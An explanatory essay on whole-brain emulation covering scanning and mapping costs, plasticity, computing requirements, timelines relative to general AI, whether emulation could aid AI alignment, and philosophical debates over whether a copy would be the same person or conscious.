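The gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres wide. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Maximilian Schons, who led the team behind the 2025 report on brain emulation, therefore calls for images with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) measuring 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. At 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains 10^15 voxels. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so a full scan would produce about 1.2 × 10^21 voxels, or roughly a zettabyte of data at one byte per voxel. The world's total data storage in 2025 was tens or hundreds of zettabytes.

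No known technique could collect this much detail from a living brain. MRI is far too coarse, and light scatters too much to give sharp images deep inside the tissue.

The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that 20 electron microscopes could scan a mouse brain in about five years. That is 100 microscope-years for 500 cubic millimetres. A human brain is 2,400 times larger and would take 240,000 microscope-years at the same rate. If each microscope cost $2 million and lasted five years, the microscopes alone would cost almost $100 billion. Such microscopes cost from about $500,000 to $10 million, so the total could be several times smaller or larger.

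Expansion microscopy may be cheaper. Technicians embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water, which enlarges the tissue until a light microscope can resolve synapses. A human brain expanded 24 times in each direction would fill about 18 cubic metres and weigh 19 tonnes. With LICONN, one of the most advanced versions, a standard microscope imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of original tissue in six and a half hours. At that rate, imaging a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years, more than electron microscopy would need.

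An existing microscope design called ExA-SPIM records voxels 56 times as fast, though not yet at the resolution needed. If engineers could combine its speed with LICONN's resolution, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years. Enough microscopes to finish in one year would cost $3 billion to $4 billion, at $175,000 to $250,000 each. Technicians would also have to process 1.2 million blocks of tissue. At about an hour and a half per block, that is a year's work for about 1,000 people.

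Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry, while expansion also lets technicians use antibodies to light up particular molecules. They can label four to six kinds of molecule in one round and perhaps 20 over several, though each round adds imaging time. The process destroys the brain, so a team that left out an important molecule could not go back and label it.

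### Turning images into a wiring map

Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Correcting the software's tracing errors then took about 33 person-years. In larger brains, this proofreading accounts for most of the cost. Wellcome estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, that proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the whole project would take up to 17 years.

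Two years later, in an essay for Asimov Press, Schons estimated that a mouse connectome would cost about $100 million and take five years. The new estimate relies on expansion microscopy and two further advances. E11 Bio, a non-profit, gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which acts as a barcode that lets software match fragments of the same cell. Google's PATHFINDER software allows proofreading at about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, 84 times the rate implied by Wellcome's figures.

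The projected cost has therefore fallen by a factor of roughly 70 to 200, but nobody has mapped a mouse brain at either price. In recent projects, mapping has cost about $100 per neuron for larval zebrafish and about $1,000 for rodents. The cost per neuron affects the price of a human connectome more than any other assumption about mapping. A human connectome would cost $86 trillion at $1,000 per neuron, $86 billion at $1, and $8.6 billion at 10 cents. The last figure is about what the largest scientific projects have cost.

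Size also makes errors harder to avoid. A nerve fibre one centimetre long crosses about 330,000 sections, each 30 nanometres thick. If the software makes an error in only one section in 100,000, it will make about three along that fibre.

### The rules by which neurons change

Besides the map, a modeller needs rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds, and for how its connections change over minutes, days and years. Physiologists have understood the basic equations for the fast responses for decades, and the fly models show that even very simple versions can explain a lot. The changes in connections, called plasticity, are much less well understood, and most models leave them out. Without plasticity, a human copy could not learn, and its behaviour might stay plausible for only seconds or minutes.

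Plasticity is hard to measure because imaging a synapse in full detail destroys it. Researchers can compare synapses from animals that have learned something with synapses from animals that haven't, but they can't image the same synapse this way before and after it changes. Neurons grown in a dish allow repeated measurements, but the conditions are artificial. Existing mathematical rules for plasticity reproduce how synapses respond to particular patterns of laboratory stimulation, but nobody knows whether the rules hold for the brain's ordinary activity.

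Some of a brain's function may be predictable from its structure. In 2021 Holler and colleagues found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex predicts its strength. Schons suggests recording activity in many small pieces of brain, mapping the structure of the same pieces, and training software to predict activity from structure. The first such dataset in a mammal covered one cubic millimetre and cost about $100 million. Schons calls this approach speculative, and even if it worked, recordings lasting a few hours would reveal little about changes that take weeks.

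A more direct approach would be to grow neurons of every type, stimulate them in controlled ways, and preserve them at chosen moments to see what had changed. At $30 to $100 per measurement, a million measurements would cost up to $100 million. A hundred million measurements would cost several billion dollars, as much as the lower estimates for scanning. Nobody knows how many are needed. If people differ mainly in their wiring and share most of the rules, researchers would pay most of this cost only once.

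Drugs and sleep loss give some idea of what a slightly wrong learning rule might do. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation. Common antidepressants change how people process emotion, and lack of sleep disrupts the storage of what they have learned. Yet people who lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. By analogy, a copy with a small error in its learning rule would probably be coherent and recognisable at first. Over months, the way it learns and handles emotions might change, and so might its personality. It might also enter states that no living brain can reach.

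A short test would miss this kind of drift. The roadmap's standard of keeping errors below the brain's own noise might not prevent it, because random noise tends to average out, while a biased learning rule keeps pushing the synapses in the same direction.

### Running one copy

Hardware estimates depend on the model. One of the human-scale reference models that Zanichelli and colleagues analysed divides each neuron into five electrical compartments and lets synapses change briefly in strength. It has 170 trillion synapses, and the computer updates each of them 10,000 times a second, using about eight operations each time:

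1.7 × 10^14 × 10^4 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second

The neurons add only about 2 percent. An H100, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit for counting AI hardware, can do about 6.7 × 10^13 operations a second on irregular work of this kind, so the arithmetic alone would need about 200,000 chips. Moving the data would need about 9 million. At 16 bytes per synapse per update, the chips would have to read 2.7 × 10^19 bytes a second, and each can read about 3 × 10^12.

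Almost all of that work is unnecessary, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, and a synapse's state decays predictably between spikes. A program can therefore recalculate a synapse only when a spike reaches it, which cuts the total computing load by a factor of perhaps 10 to 50.

The limit then becomes memory, because the chips must store every synapse whether it is active or not. Adding long-term plasticity raises the requirement to about 32 bytes per synapse, or 5.4 petabytes (5.4 × 10^15 bytes) in total. Storing some numbers less precisely reduces this to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory:

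3.5 × 10^15 ÷ 8 × 10^10 ≈ 44,000 chips

Deleting the weakest synapses might shrink the total to between 1 and 2 petabytes, though nobody has checked how that would affect a detailed brain model. Running one copy at human speed would therefore take roughly 10,000 to 40,000 chips, or half as many if each chip had twice the memory.

| Assumption | H100-class chips for one copy |
|---|---|
| Update every synapse at every step | About 9 million |
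| Update synapses only when spikes arrive, and keep them all | About 40,000 |
| Also delete weak synapses until 1 petabyte remains | About 10,000 |
| Reproduce only the brain's useful computation, at 10^15 operations per second | About 15, counting arithmetic alone |

The last row uses Joe Carlsmith's 2020 central estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain's performance at its tasks. A program could match that performance without being a copy of anyone. Developers might train a smaller network to imitate a finished emulation, but they don't know whether it would capture how a person's beliefs and memories develop over years. To find out, they might have to run the full emulation for that long.

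The range also depends on thousands of chips exchanging signals fast enough, and Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks. The 86-billion-neuron model at Fudan University needed about ten hours to reproduce five minutes of brain activity, even with much simpler neurons. Even with better links, a copy on this hardware could not run much faster than a person. Each step of the simulation represents 100 microseconds, and every chip has to finish it before the next begins. At ten times human speed, a step would have to take 10 microseconds, but the neuron calculations alone take about 11 on a system of 20,000 chips.

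*AI 2027* forecast that the world's AI chips would be equivalent to about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. If used for nothing else, those chips could run 1,000 to 4,000 copies at the end of 2026 and 2,500 to 10,000 at the end of 2027. One percent of the 2026 stock could run 10 to 40. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, each copy would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. Economic models treat such running costs as the minimum a copy would be paid.

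### Dates for emulation and for general AI

Schons predicted in Asimov Press that a human brain will probably run on a computer within the next few decades, but not within the next few years. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, also estimated that human emulation was a few decades away, and that emulations of larval zebrafish and fruit flies were three to eight years away. Both forecasts draw on the 2025 report, which Schons led and the institute's Anton Arkhipov co-wrote, so they are not independent. In 1989 Ralph Merkle predicted that the wiring map alone was also a few decades away.

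Recording brain activity is progressing more slowly than mapping brain structure. On current trends, Schons expects that a whole mouse brain will be recorded late this century, if ever, and that reaching a whole human brain will take centuries. Any forecast that a human brain will be copied within a few decades therefore depends on researchers learning to infer what neurons do from their structure and chemistry.

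Forecasts for general AI, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, now mostly range from a couple of years to about twenty years away. Money explains part of the difference from forecasts for brain emulation. AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while Schons's team estimated that basic neuroscience received about $8 billion worldwide over ten years. AI developers also don't need to understand or map a brain to make progress.

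General AI might then bring emulation forward by tracing neurons and designing experiments, but some steps would still take time. Cultured neurons take one to three months to mature, preparing tissue takes weeks, and a careful team would test the whole process on mice before destroying a human brain. These steps might take six months if everything goes well, but a year or more is more likely. On this reasoning, a human emulation would still come after general AI, but perhaps much sooner than the few decades given in forecasts.

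### Would emulation be a safer route to machine intelligence?

Some supporters of emulation hope it will make AI safer. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the idea that machines built like human brains might be easier to align with human values. Developers don't know how to specify those values, but a faithful copy of a decent person would already have them. A laboratory could copy people it trusted and have the copies work on alignment, or gradually make a copy more intelligent.

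Schons first took up brain emulation largely for this reason. In the Asimov Press essay, Schons is less certain that it would help, because AI is advancing so quickly, and puts more weight on the benefits for science and medicine.

Timing is the most serious difficulty. If general AI comes first, trusted copies will not be available at the start of the period in which they were supposed to help. Copies would also be expensive. At $40,000 an hour, a copy working at human speed would cost about 200 times as much as a senior professional paid $200 an hour. The 20,000 chips it needed could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each. Better hardware would reduce the cost of running both emulations and AI models.

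A copy would not necessarily be trustworthy either. Human values include ambition and resentment, and nobody knows how a decent person would behave after being copied, sped up or made more intelligent. A small error in the learning rules could also change the values that made the person worth copying. Developers can test and retrain an AI model many times without first destroying a brain, though their methods for aligning AI are also imperfect. Researchers who only want to understand human values better can study living people.

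The proposal makes most sense if governments halt the development of advanced AI and the halt lasts long enough for emulation to catch up. A simple model shows how much speeding up the research might help. Suppose the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month and emulation would take T months. The halt then lasts long enough with probability e^(−hT). Finishing Δ months sooner raises that probability by about hΔe^(−hT). This gain is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT).

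As a rough guess, spending $100 million on emulation research before general AI exists would let emulation be finished 0.3 months sooner. If emulation would otherwise take 12 months, that would raise the chance of success by at most about 0.9 percentage points. Saving three months would add about ten points. The estimated saving is small because AI could later redo much of today's work quickly, while the slowest steps, such as growing neurons and testing the process on mice, would still have to follow.

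## Thought experiments about whether a copy is the same person

Every known way of scanning a human brain in enough detail would destroy it. People considering a scan would want to know whether they would wake up as the copy or die and leave a replacement behind. No experiment can answer this, because the copy would believe it had survived in either case, so philosophers have used imaginary cases instead. Most of these cases assume that the copy is accurate and conscious, so only identity is in doubt.

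### Parfit's teletransporter

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a traveller who steps into a machine on Earth and presses a green button. A scanner destroys his body while recording the exact state of every cell, then sends the record to Mars by radio. Another machine there builds an exact copy of his body out of new matter. About an hour after the traveller pressed the button, a man wakes up on Mars who remembers pressing it and has the traveller's shaving cut on his lip.

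Many readers regard this as a fast way to travel. Parfit then changes the story so that, years later, the man presses the button again but stays on Earth, because a new scanner has recorded him without destroying him. He can talk over an intercom to the copy who has just woken on Mars, whom Parfit calls his Replica. The new scanner has damaged the heart of the man on Earth, and he has only a few days to live. The Replica tries to console him. The Replica loves the same woman, will help to bring up the children and will finish the half-written book.

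In this "Branch-Line Case" the two men seem plainly to be different people, since the man on Mars feels nothing when the man on Earth pinches himself. But the machine on Mars built this Replica in the same way as all the earlier ones. If this Replica is someone else, perhaps the earlier ones were too, and the traveller died on his first trip.

Parfit's Replicas are flesh and blood. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, extends the reasoning to digital copies, which keep the brain's functional organisation but not its material. He describes three procedures:

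- in destructive uploading, technicians build a computer model from a scan that destroys the brain;
- in nondestructive uploading, they obtain the same model and leave the brain unharmed;
- in gradual uploading, tiny robots attach themselves to neurons, learn to imitate them and take their places one at a time, until the whole brain is artificial.

Only destructive uploading resembles anything that laboratories do today. It still raises the puzzle of the Branch-Line Case, because a scan is a file that its owner can run twice.

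### The branching argument

Suppose someone does run the file twice and calls the results A and B. Four claims then seem hard to deny:

1. The original is the same person as A.
2. The original is the same person as B.
3. If the original is the same person as A and the same person as B, then A is the same person as B.
4. A and B are two people.

These claims cannot all be true. Claim 3 reflects how identity works. If Bertie is Russell, and Russell wrote a book, then Bertie wrote it. Claim 4 is hard to give up because A and B could live on opposite sides of the world and have nothing to do with each other. Parfit imagines two such people playing tennis years later without recognising each other. Anyone who rejects claim 4 has to say that one person is playing against himself. It is also hard to accept only one of claims 1 and 2, since A and B came from the same file in the same way.

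People who think that identity depends on psychological continuity usually reject claims 1 and 2, but only when there are two copies. On Parfit's definition of their view, a later person is the same as an earlier one if an overlapping chain of memories and other psychological links joins them, the chain has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched. The chain must be strong at every point, which means that over any day at least half as many direct links must hold as hold over a day in nearly everyone's life. On the narrow version of this view, the right cause is the normal one, a living brain, which rules out copies. On the wide version, any reliable cause will do, so a single copy would be the same person as the original.

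The no-branching clause removes the contradiction, but it makes the traveller's survival depend on what happens elsewhere. Suppose his record goes to Mars and also to Io, a moon of Jupiter. If the scientists on Io ignore it, he wakes up on Mars and lives on. If they build a second Replica a week later, he ceases to exist at that moment, and a new person takes over his body on Mars without anyone there noticing. The philosopher Bernard Williams objected to this kind of result because he held that whether some future person will be me should depend only on how that person and I are related, and that something so important should not depend on a trivial fact.

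Closest-continuer theories, on which a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, have the same problem. The copy is the original person if the biological brain does not survive the scan, but someone else if it does, so the copy's identity depends on what happens to another body. If two copies are made from one file and the brain does not survive, neither copy is more closely related to the original person than the other.

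David Lewis questioned an assumption behind the first three claims, that "the original" refers to one person. He proposed that two people shared the body before the split. Parfit calls this ingenious but thinks it distorts the concept of a person too much. Lewis's proposal would also mean that the number of people in a room today could depend on how many copies someone makes next year.

### Parfit's answer

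In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit reaches his own answer through a surgical case. People have survived with only one working hemisphere of the brain. In the first version of the case, a man is dying, and surgeons move one of his hemispheres into the healthy body of his identical twin, whose own brain has failed, and destroy the other hemisphere. The man would presumably survive. In the second version, he is one of triplets, and the surgeons move one hemisphere into each of his brothers. Two people wake up with his memories and character. His relation to each of them is the same as if the other transplant had failed, in which case he would have survived. Parfit asks how the man could fail to survive when both transplants succeed.

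He accepts that the best description of this case is that neither survivor is the original, so he too gives up claims 1 and 2. But he denies that division is anything like death, because he thinks what matters in survival is the psychological relation itself, which can hold with both survivors. Someone who treats division as death is like someone who refuses a drug that would double their remaining years, except that after division the extra years run side by side.

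Division might still be somewhat worse than ordinary life, because both survivors would want to write the same book and neither could have a partner's undivided attention. But it might be better if the original had wanted to be both a novelist and a philosopher.

This answer depends on what Parfit calls reductionism, the view that a person's existence consists in a brain, a body and a series of connected mental events, with no further fact about who is who. He compares people to clubs. If a club stops meeting and, years later, some of its members start one with the same name and rules, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club, even for someone who knows everything that happened.

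Parfit's main argument for extending this to people is a range of imaginary operations. In the mildest, surgeons replace a few of his cells and he acquires one of Greta Garbo's traits. In the most extreme, they destroy his body and build a replica of Garbo at the age of 30. He survives the mildest and obviously does not survive the most extreme, but any two neighbouring operations differ only by a few cells and one small trait. Either there is a sharp line between life and death that nobody could detect, or in the middle cases it is neither true nor false that he survives. A soul that either stays or goes could supply a sharp line, but Parfit finds no good evidence for souls and concludes that the question of whether he survives has no answer in the middle cases.

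Parfit's argument is strong, but it implies that the man on the Branch Line has prospects about as good as ordinary survival. He would lose little more than a few days that the Replica will not remember. Parfit (1987) concedes that such claims are hard to believe even for someone who accepts reductionism. In a reply to critics, Chalmers raises a deeper problem. People care about memory and continuity largely because they take them as signs that they themselves will exist in the future. If there is no deep fact about whether they will, it is unclear why they should keep caring about memory and continuity in that special way. Chalmers leans towards accepting that there may be no reason to, though he finds it impossible to stop.

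There is also a medical objection. Hermida's *Thought experiments, sentience, and animalism* cites Lukas Meier's argument that nobody could split the brainstem even in principle, which would make complete division impossible. Parfit had already conceded that surgeons would probably never be able to divide the lower brain. The objection has little force against digital copies, because running a file twice does not require dividing anything.

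### Branching identity

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, favor the view that a person can split. Michael Cerullo has also defended this view, on which one mind can have several descendants, each with an equal claim to continue it. It fits how things would seem to A and B, who would each remember a single unbroken life. On this view, nobody's survival would depend on events near Jupiter, and a biological brain would have no automatic priority over a digital one.

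This view requires giving up claim 3. If the original continues as both A and B, and A and B are different people, then "the same person" no longer means identity in the strict sense. Defenders may accept this, since everyday talk about people is rarely so strict. But a relation that links one earlier person to several later ones, and that preserves everything worth wanting in survival, is very close to the one Parfit describes, and it is hard to see what calling it identity adds.

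Another version distinguishes types from tokens. A novel is a type, and each printed copy is a token of it. Wiley and Koene use this comparison, and *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* uses the distinction to build an account of identity that permits branching. A and B could then be two tokens of one person, and claim 4 would be true of tokens but false of types.

In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object of this sort, which could have many instances, as a book has many copies. Goldwater also points out that the leading theories of identity assume the opposite, that a mind is a particular concrete thing. An abstract object does not seem able to have a headache. A and B would also start to differ as soon as they woke, so defenders of this version need to explain when they stop being the same mind.

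### People as animals

The philosopher Eric Olson notes that the case for surviving an upload relies on the widely held assumption that identity consists in psychological continuity. Animalists such as Olson reject this assumption and hold that each of us is an animal, a biological organism. On their view, claims 1 and 2 are false even when there is only one copy, because a digital copy is not an organism.

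According to Hermida, this view is attractive because people looking in a mirror see an animal, and if the person is that animal, philosophers do not have to explain how a person and an animal could be two separate things in one place. Williams gave physical continuity further support with an example in which a surgeon tells a prisoner that he will be in agony, and that during the agony the surgeon will replace his memories and character with Napoleon's. The prisoner would hardly be relieved. He would expect to feel all of the pain, even though by the end the person feeling it would have no psychological continuity with him.

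Brain transplants are the main difficulty for animalism. In 1963 Sydney Shoemaker imagined a surgeon putting Brown's brain into Robinson's body. The man who wakes up recognises Brown's wife and says he is Brown, and most people agree that he is. Animalists can agree too, because the whole brain includes the centre that controls breathing, heartbeat and other vital functions. On their view, the operation reduces the animal to a brain and then gives it a new body.

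Animalists have more trouble if the surgeon moves only the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, and leaves a living body behind. Most people expect to go where their cerebrum goes, but the animal stays. Hermida responds by amending animalism to require that the persisting animal have at least minimal sentience. On her account, the brainstem regulates the body and also produces a primitive feeling of the body's condition. The animal left behind would still have that feeling, so the person would stay with it.

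The amendment makes feeling part of the biological view, but on this view someone else would still wake up with all the person's memories and plans. Many people will find it hard to believe that they would be the one left behind. The amended view also doesn't allow a person to survive as a digital copy, since Hermida holds that we could not exist without being organisms.

### The jump from brain to computer

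Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubt that a person would survive destructive uploading, and their reason does not depend on people being animals. They argue that objects, at least if they are substances, move along continuous paths. An uploaded person would be in a skull at one moment and in a computer the next, perhaps on another continent, without passing through the places in between. They conclude that the original person would not be in the computer.

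Chalmers answers with the example of Yale University, which moved to New Haven and could have done so the moment someone issued a decree, without passing through the towns on the way. Electronic databases also move like this. These examples show that some objects can change place discontinuously. They don't settle the matter for people, because a university's location depends partly on where its governors say it is, and nobody thinks that about a person. However, Corabi and Schneider mean their argument to hold even if people are ordinary material things, and in that case they need to explain why people can't move discontinuously when universities can.

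They raise the same objection to gradual uploading, and add that if it preserved a stream of consciousness, someone could duplicate the stream in several places. Chalmers thinks they misunderstand the procedure. The brain goes from wholly biological to 99 percent biological, then 98 percent, and the artificial parts work with the rest throughout. A computer never assembles a finished copy from stored data. A backup that has no effect on the brain is not yet part of the person. If two sets of artificial parts both drove the brain and later separated, that would be another case of division, which is a problem for theories of identity whether or not uploading is possible.

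### Chalmers's two arguments

Chalmers is undecided about whether a person survives destructive uploading, and he gives an argument for each side. In the pessimistic argument, a nondestructive scan of Dave leaves two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It is natural to think that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends because he is Dave, and that DigiDave is not Dave. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, destroying BioDave would not turn DigiDave into Dave, so destructive uploading would kill Dave.

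The optimistic argument starts with a case in which doctors replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. After one month he is surely still Dave. Each later change is just as small, so he is still Dave after 100 months, when his brain is wholly artificial. The doctors could also replace his brain faster, over hours, minutes or even seconds. If Dave survives a replacement that takes seconds, it is hard to see why he would not survive an instant one, which is a form of destructive uploading.

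The conclusions contradict each other, so at least one argument has a false premise. Chalmers thinks an optimist should treat the nondestructive scan as a division, in which Dave survives in the sense that matters as both BioDave and DigiDave. He thinks a pessimist should say that the half-replaced brains in gradual replacement are vital to passing identity on, and that instant replacement leaves them out. His instincts favour the optimist, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan. He would gladly accept gradual replacement because it could keep consciousness continuous. Philosophers also use gradual replacement to argue that a finished copy would be conscious.

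### Many small replacements and one large one

Wiley and Koene consider this preference for gradual replacement a mistake. They compare gradual replacement and scan-and-copy by way of a third procedure, instantaneous replacement, in which artificial neurons travel to every biological neuron, learn what it does and all take over together when someone flips a switch. To keep practical faults out of the discussion, they stipulate that all three procedures produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. They argue as follows:

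1. Scan-and-copy and instantaneous replacement are equivalent as far as identity is concerned.
2. Instantaneous replacement and gradual replacement are equivalent too.
3. So scan-and-copy and gradual replacement are equivalent, and a person survives either both or neither.

Their case for step 1 is mainly about distance. Scan-and-copy may build the new brain across the room, but replacement also moves each neuron's function, by roughly 10 to 100 microns, because an artificial neuron cannot occupy the same place as the neuron it replaces. Anyone who thinks distance matters has to say how many microns are too many, or accept that a copy contains less of the original person the farther away it is.

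This argument is persuasive. Chalmers's version of gradual uploading also allows the brain's processing to move by radio to a computer elsewhere, which suggests that distance is not what worries people. Wiley and Koene weaken their case by adding that the small jumps total hundreds or thousands of kilometres over a whole brain. That total combines short jumps by many separate parts, so it does not show that anything moved that far.

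Step 2 is about the speed of replacement. Replacing a human brain in 100 days would require replacing 10,000 neurons every second, and doing it in one day would require a million a second. If people survive slow replacement but not instantaneous replacement, then either there is an exact speed above which they die or survival gradually decreases as the speed rises. Wiley and Koene find both ideas implausible and point out that no test could detect the difference.

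The step resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, which leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Wiley and Koene reply that everyone agrees a heap differs from a grain, whereas people dispute whether slow and instant replacement differ at all. That is true, but it protects their argument less than they suppose. The puzzle shows that a series of harmless-looking steps can lead from a truth to a falsehood. Someone with an independent reason to think that slow and instant replacement differ can therefore keep that belief even if they cannot say where the change occurs.

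It also doesn't help much that the finished brains are identical, because whether something is the same thing as before often depends on its history. An orchestra that replaces one player a year is still the same orchestra when none of the original players remain. If the owner instead replaces everyone in one afternoon, it is much less clear that the orchestra has survived, even if the final players are the same in both cases. Parfit similarly distinguishes a long series of small changes, which leaves a working brain in existence throughout, from destroying the whole brain and building another, which breaks its physical continuity.

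Speed might also matter because in gradual replacement each artificial neuron exchanges signals with biological ones for a time, which never happens in instantaneous replacement. Signals need only a fraction of a second to cross the brain. At a million neurons a second, a one-day procedure changes about a ten-thousandth of one percent of the brain in a tenth of a second, so old and new parts have plenty of time to interact. They would not have enough time in a procedure that took a microsecond. The boundary between gradual and instantaneous replacement is therefore blurred but not arbitrary, since it depends on how long signals take to cross the brain.

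This reply is open to an objection. If surgeons replaced 99 percent of a brain in one operation, the few remaining old neurons would still work with the new ones, but few people would stake their lives on that being enough to survive. Defenders of gradual replacement have to say how much of the brain must carry over at each stage, and they must also assume that a person is a continuing physical process. Anyone who thinks preserving memory and character is enough will see no reason to care whether old and new neurons ever worked together.

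Wiley and Koene have therefore not proved that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy are equivalent, though they have shown that a procedure is not preferable just because it is slow and close to the brain. Even a proof of equivalence would not settle whether people survive the procedures. Wiley and Koene recommend concluding that people survive both, but someone who is sure that scan-and-copy kills could conclude from the same equivalence that gradual replacement kills too.

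### A debt, a marriage and two people on Tuesday

Suppose Marta owes a bank $40,000 and is married to Tom. On Monday night a harmless scanner records her brain while she sleeps. On Tuesday a woman wakes up in Marta's bed and a digital copy wakes up in a computer. Both remember taking out the loan and marrying Tom. The theories give the following answers about this case.

| View | Whom should Marta expect to be? | Who owes the debt? | Would ending one of them be a death? |
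|---|---|---|---|
| People are animals | The woman in the bed | The woman in the bed | Ending her would be Marta's death. Ending the copy could only be someone else's. |
| People follow continuous paths (Corabi and Schneider) | The woman in the bed | The woman in the bed | The same as if people are animals |
| Closest continuer | The woman in the bed, unless her body dies overnight | Whichever of them is Marta | Ending the woman in the bed would be Marta's death, unless the copy then counts as Marta |
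| Psychological continuity without branching | Neither | Strictly, nobody | Marta has already ceased to exist. Ending either would be the death of a new person. |
| Parfit | There is no further fact to expect, and she has reason to care about both | Arguably both | Yes, but at first most of what mattered to Marta would continue |
| Branching identity | Each of them, in separate lives | Both | One branch would end and Marta would continue in the other |

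Chalmers is uncertain, so his view falls between these rows. If he treats the scan as a division, Marta survives in some sense as both, and he admits that this raises uncomfortable questions about whether they have the same rights.

The no-branching view has the strangest results. Marta could escape her debt by copying herself, but her marriage would also end while she slept. If a technician forgot to start the copy, she would still be married and owe $40,000. Williams's objection applies here too, because whether the woman who wakes up is Marta depends on whether the copy was started.

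If both women owe the debt, the bank still has no claim to $80,000, because it lent the money only once. Parfit suggests that both survivors of a division could deserve punishment or reward for what the original did. Two people can each be fully to blame for the same act, but a loan is a fixed sum, so the sensible extension of Parfit's view is to let the bank collect from either woman until it is repaid. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* also applies its account of identity to legal and moral responsibility. The marriage is harder to share, because Tom agreed to live with one person, not two.

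Marta, Tom and the bank could avoid much of this by agreeing on terms before the scan, whichever theory is true. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, treat the continuation of identity after uploading as socially constructed. On that approach, who Marta is on Tuesday would depend partly on what other people accept. This works well for debts and marriages, but it is less convincing if Marta learns on Monday that the woman in the bed will wake with a terrible headache. She will want to know whether she will feel it, and an agreement between Tom and the bank doesn't seem able to decide that. Parfit would reply that once she knows how she is related to each woman, there is nothing more for her to find out.

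Deleting the copy could be wrong even if Marta would not die, because the copy may be a person with interests of its own. A minute after waking, the copy has almost nothing that the woman in the bed lacks. A year later it has its own memories and perhaps its own friends, so deleting it would destroy much more, even on views that treat losing the first minute as trivial.

Suppose Marta has her brain scanned on Monday. With the methods now in sight, the scan would destroy her brain, and the company holding the file could start two digital copies. If a person is a living human animal, Marta would die in the scan. Closest-continuer theories hold that a person survives as whoever continues her most closely, so if the two copies are equally close, neither is Marta. Someone with only days to live might reasonably accept the uncertainty about surviving, while a healthy person of forty would be risking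 decades of life on a disputed theory.

Chalmers points out that such views already affect the instructions people should leave for their preserved brains. A person who trusts only gradual uploading could ask future doctors to revive the brain first and then replace it slowly. Conventional cryonics is meant to keep that option open. Aldehyde preservation rules it out because a brain fixed in this way will never work again, so anyone who chooses it to survive is relying on being scanned and copied.

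## Arguments about whether a copy is conscious and how much it counts

Someone who chooses scanning in order to survive is relying on the copy being conscious. If it feels nothing, no one has survived, however well it talks. The people who run a conscious copy can hurt it, and they can do things to it that nobody can do to a biological person, such as starting a second instance of it or restoring it to an earlier state.

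### Replacing neurons one at a time

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) gives the best-known argument that a copy would be conscious. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. Chalmers describes a system's functional organisation by listing its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. He holds that two systems have the same experiences if their organisation matches in enough detail to determine everything they would do, even if one is made of neurons and the other of silicon chips.

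To defend this, he assumes the opposite and follows the consequences:

1. Robot, a silicon duplicate of a person, has the same organisation as the person but feels nothing.
2. A series of systems leads from the person to Robot. At each step a chip takes over the job of one more neuron, so the organisation never changes.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience either stops at a single step or fades gradually.
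4. It does not stop at a single step, because no known law of nature makes so much depend abruptly on so small a change.
5. It does not fade, because a system in the middle, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would then be conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything he experienced.

Chalmers concludes that claim 1 is false. He imagines Joe at a basketball game, praising the bright red and yellow uniforms while seeing tepid pink and murky brown, and complaining of a throbbing headache when he feels only a faint twinge.

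If the argument works, it rules out a duplicate with no experience, but not one that sees blue where the person sees red, because the systems in between would still be right that they were seeing vivid colours. For that case Chalmers has another argument, called "dancing qualia". He divides the series into ten stages, each replacing a tenth of the brain. Red and blue are so different that at least one pair of neighbouring stages must differ noticeably. He then imagines a surgeon who builds the silicon circuit that makes the difference and installs it in the person's head as a backup, with a switch. Flipping the switch back and forth would make the person's experience jump between two colours, but even paying full attention, the person would notice nothing, because the rest of the brain would receive the same signals either way. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading.

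The switch argument does not rule out very slight differences in experience between a person and a duplicate. It also does not directly cover a duplicate that runs much faster or slower than the person, because a circuit at the wrong speed would not work in the person's brain. Chalmers sees no reason why speed alone should change how anything feels.

### Can Joe be wrong about what he feels?

The philosopher John Searle imagined the same operation from the patient's point of view. The patient realises he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain corresponds to this alarmed thought, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before.

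Some people with brain damage are blind but insist that they can see, so people can be massively wrong about their own experience. Chalmers answers that these people's reasoning is impaired, while Joe's is not. The philosopher Ned Block thinks this assumes the point at issue, as Mogensen (2025) notes in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. If silicon cannot produce experience, Joe's ability to report his experience has failed badly, even though the pattern of signals in his brain is normal.

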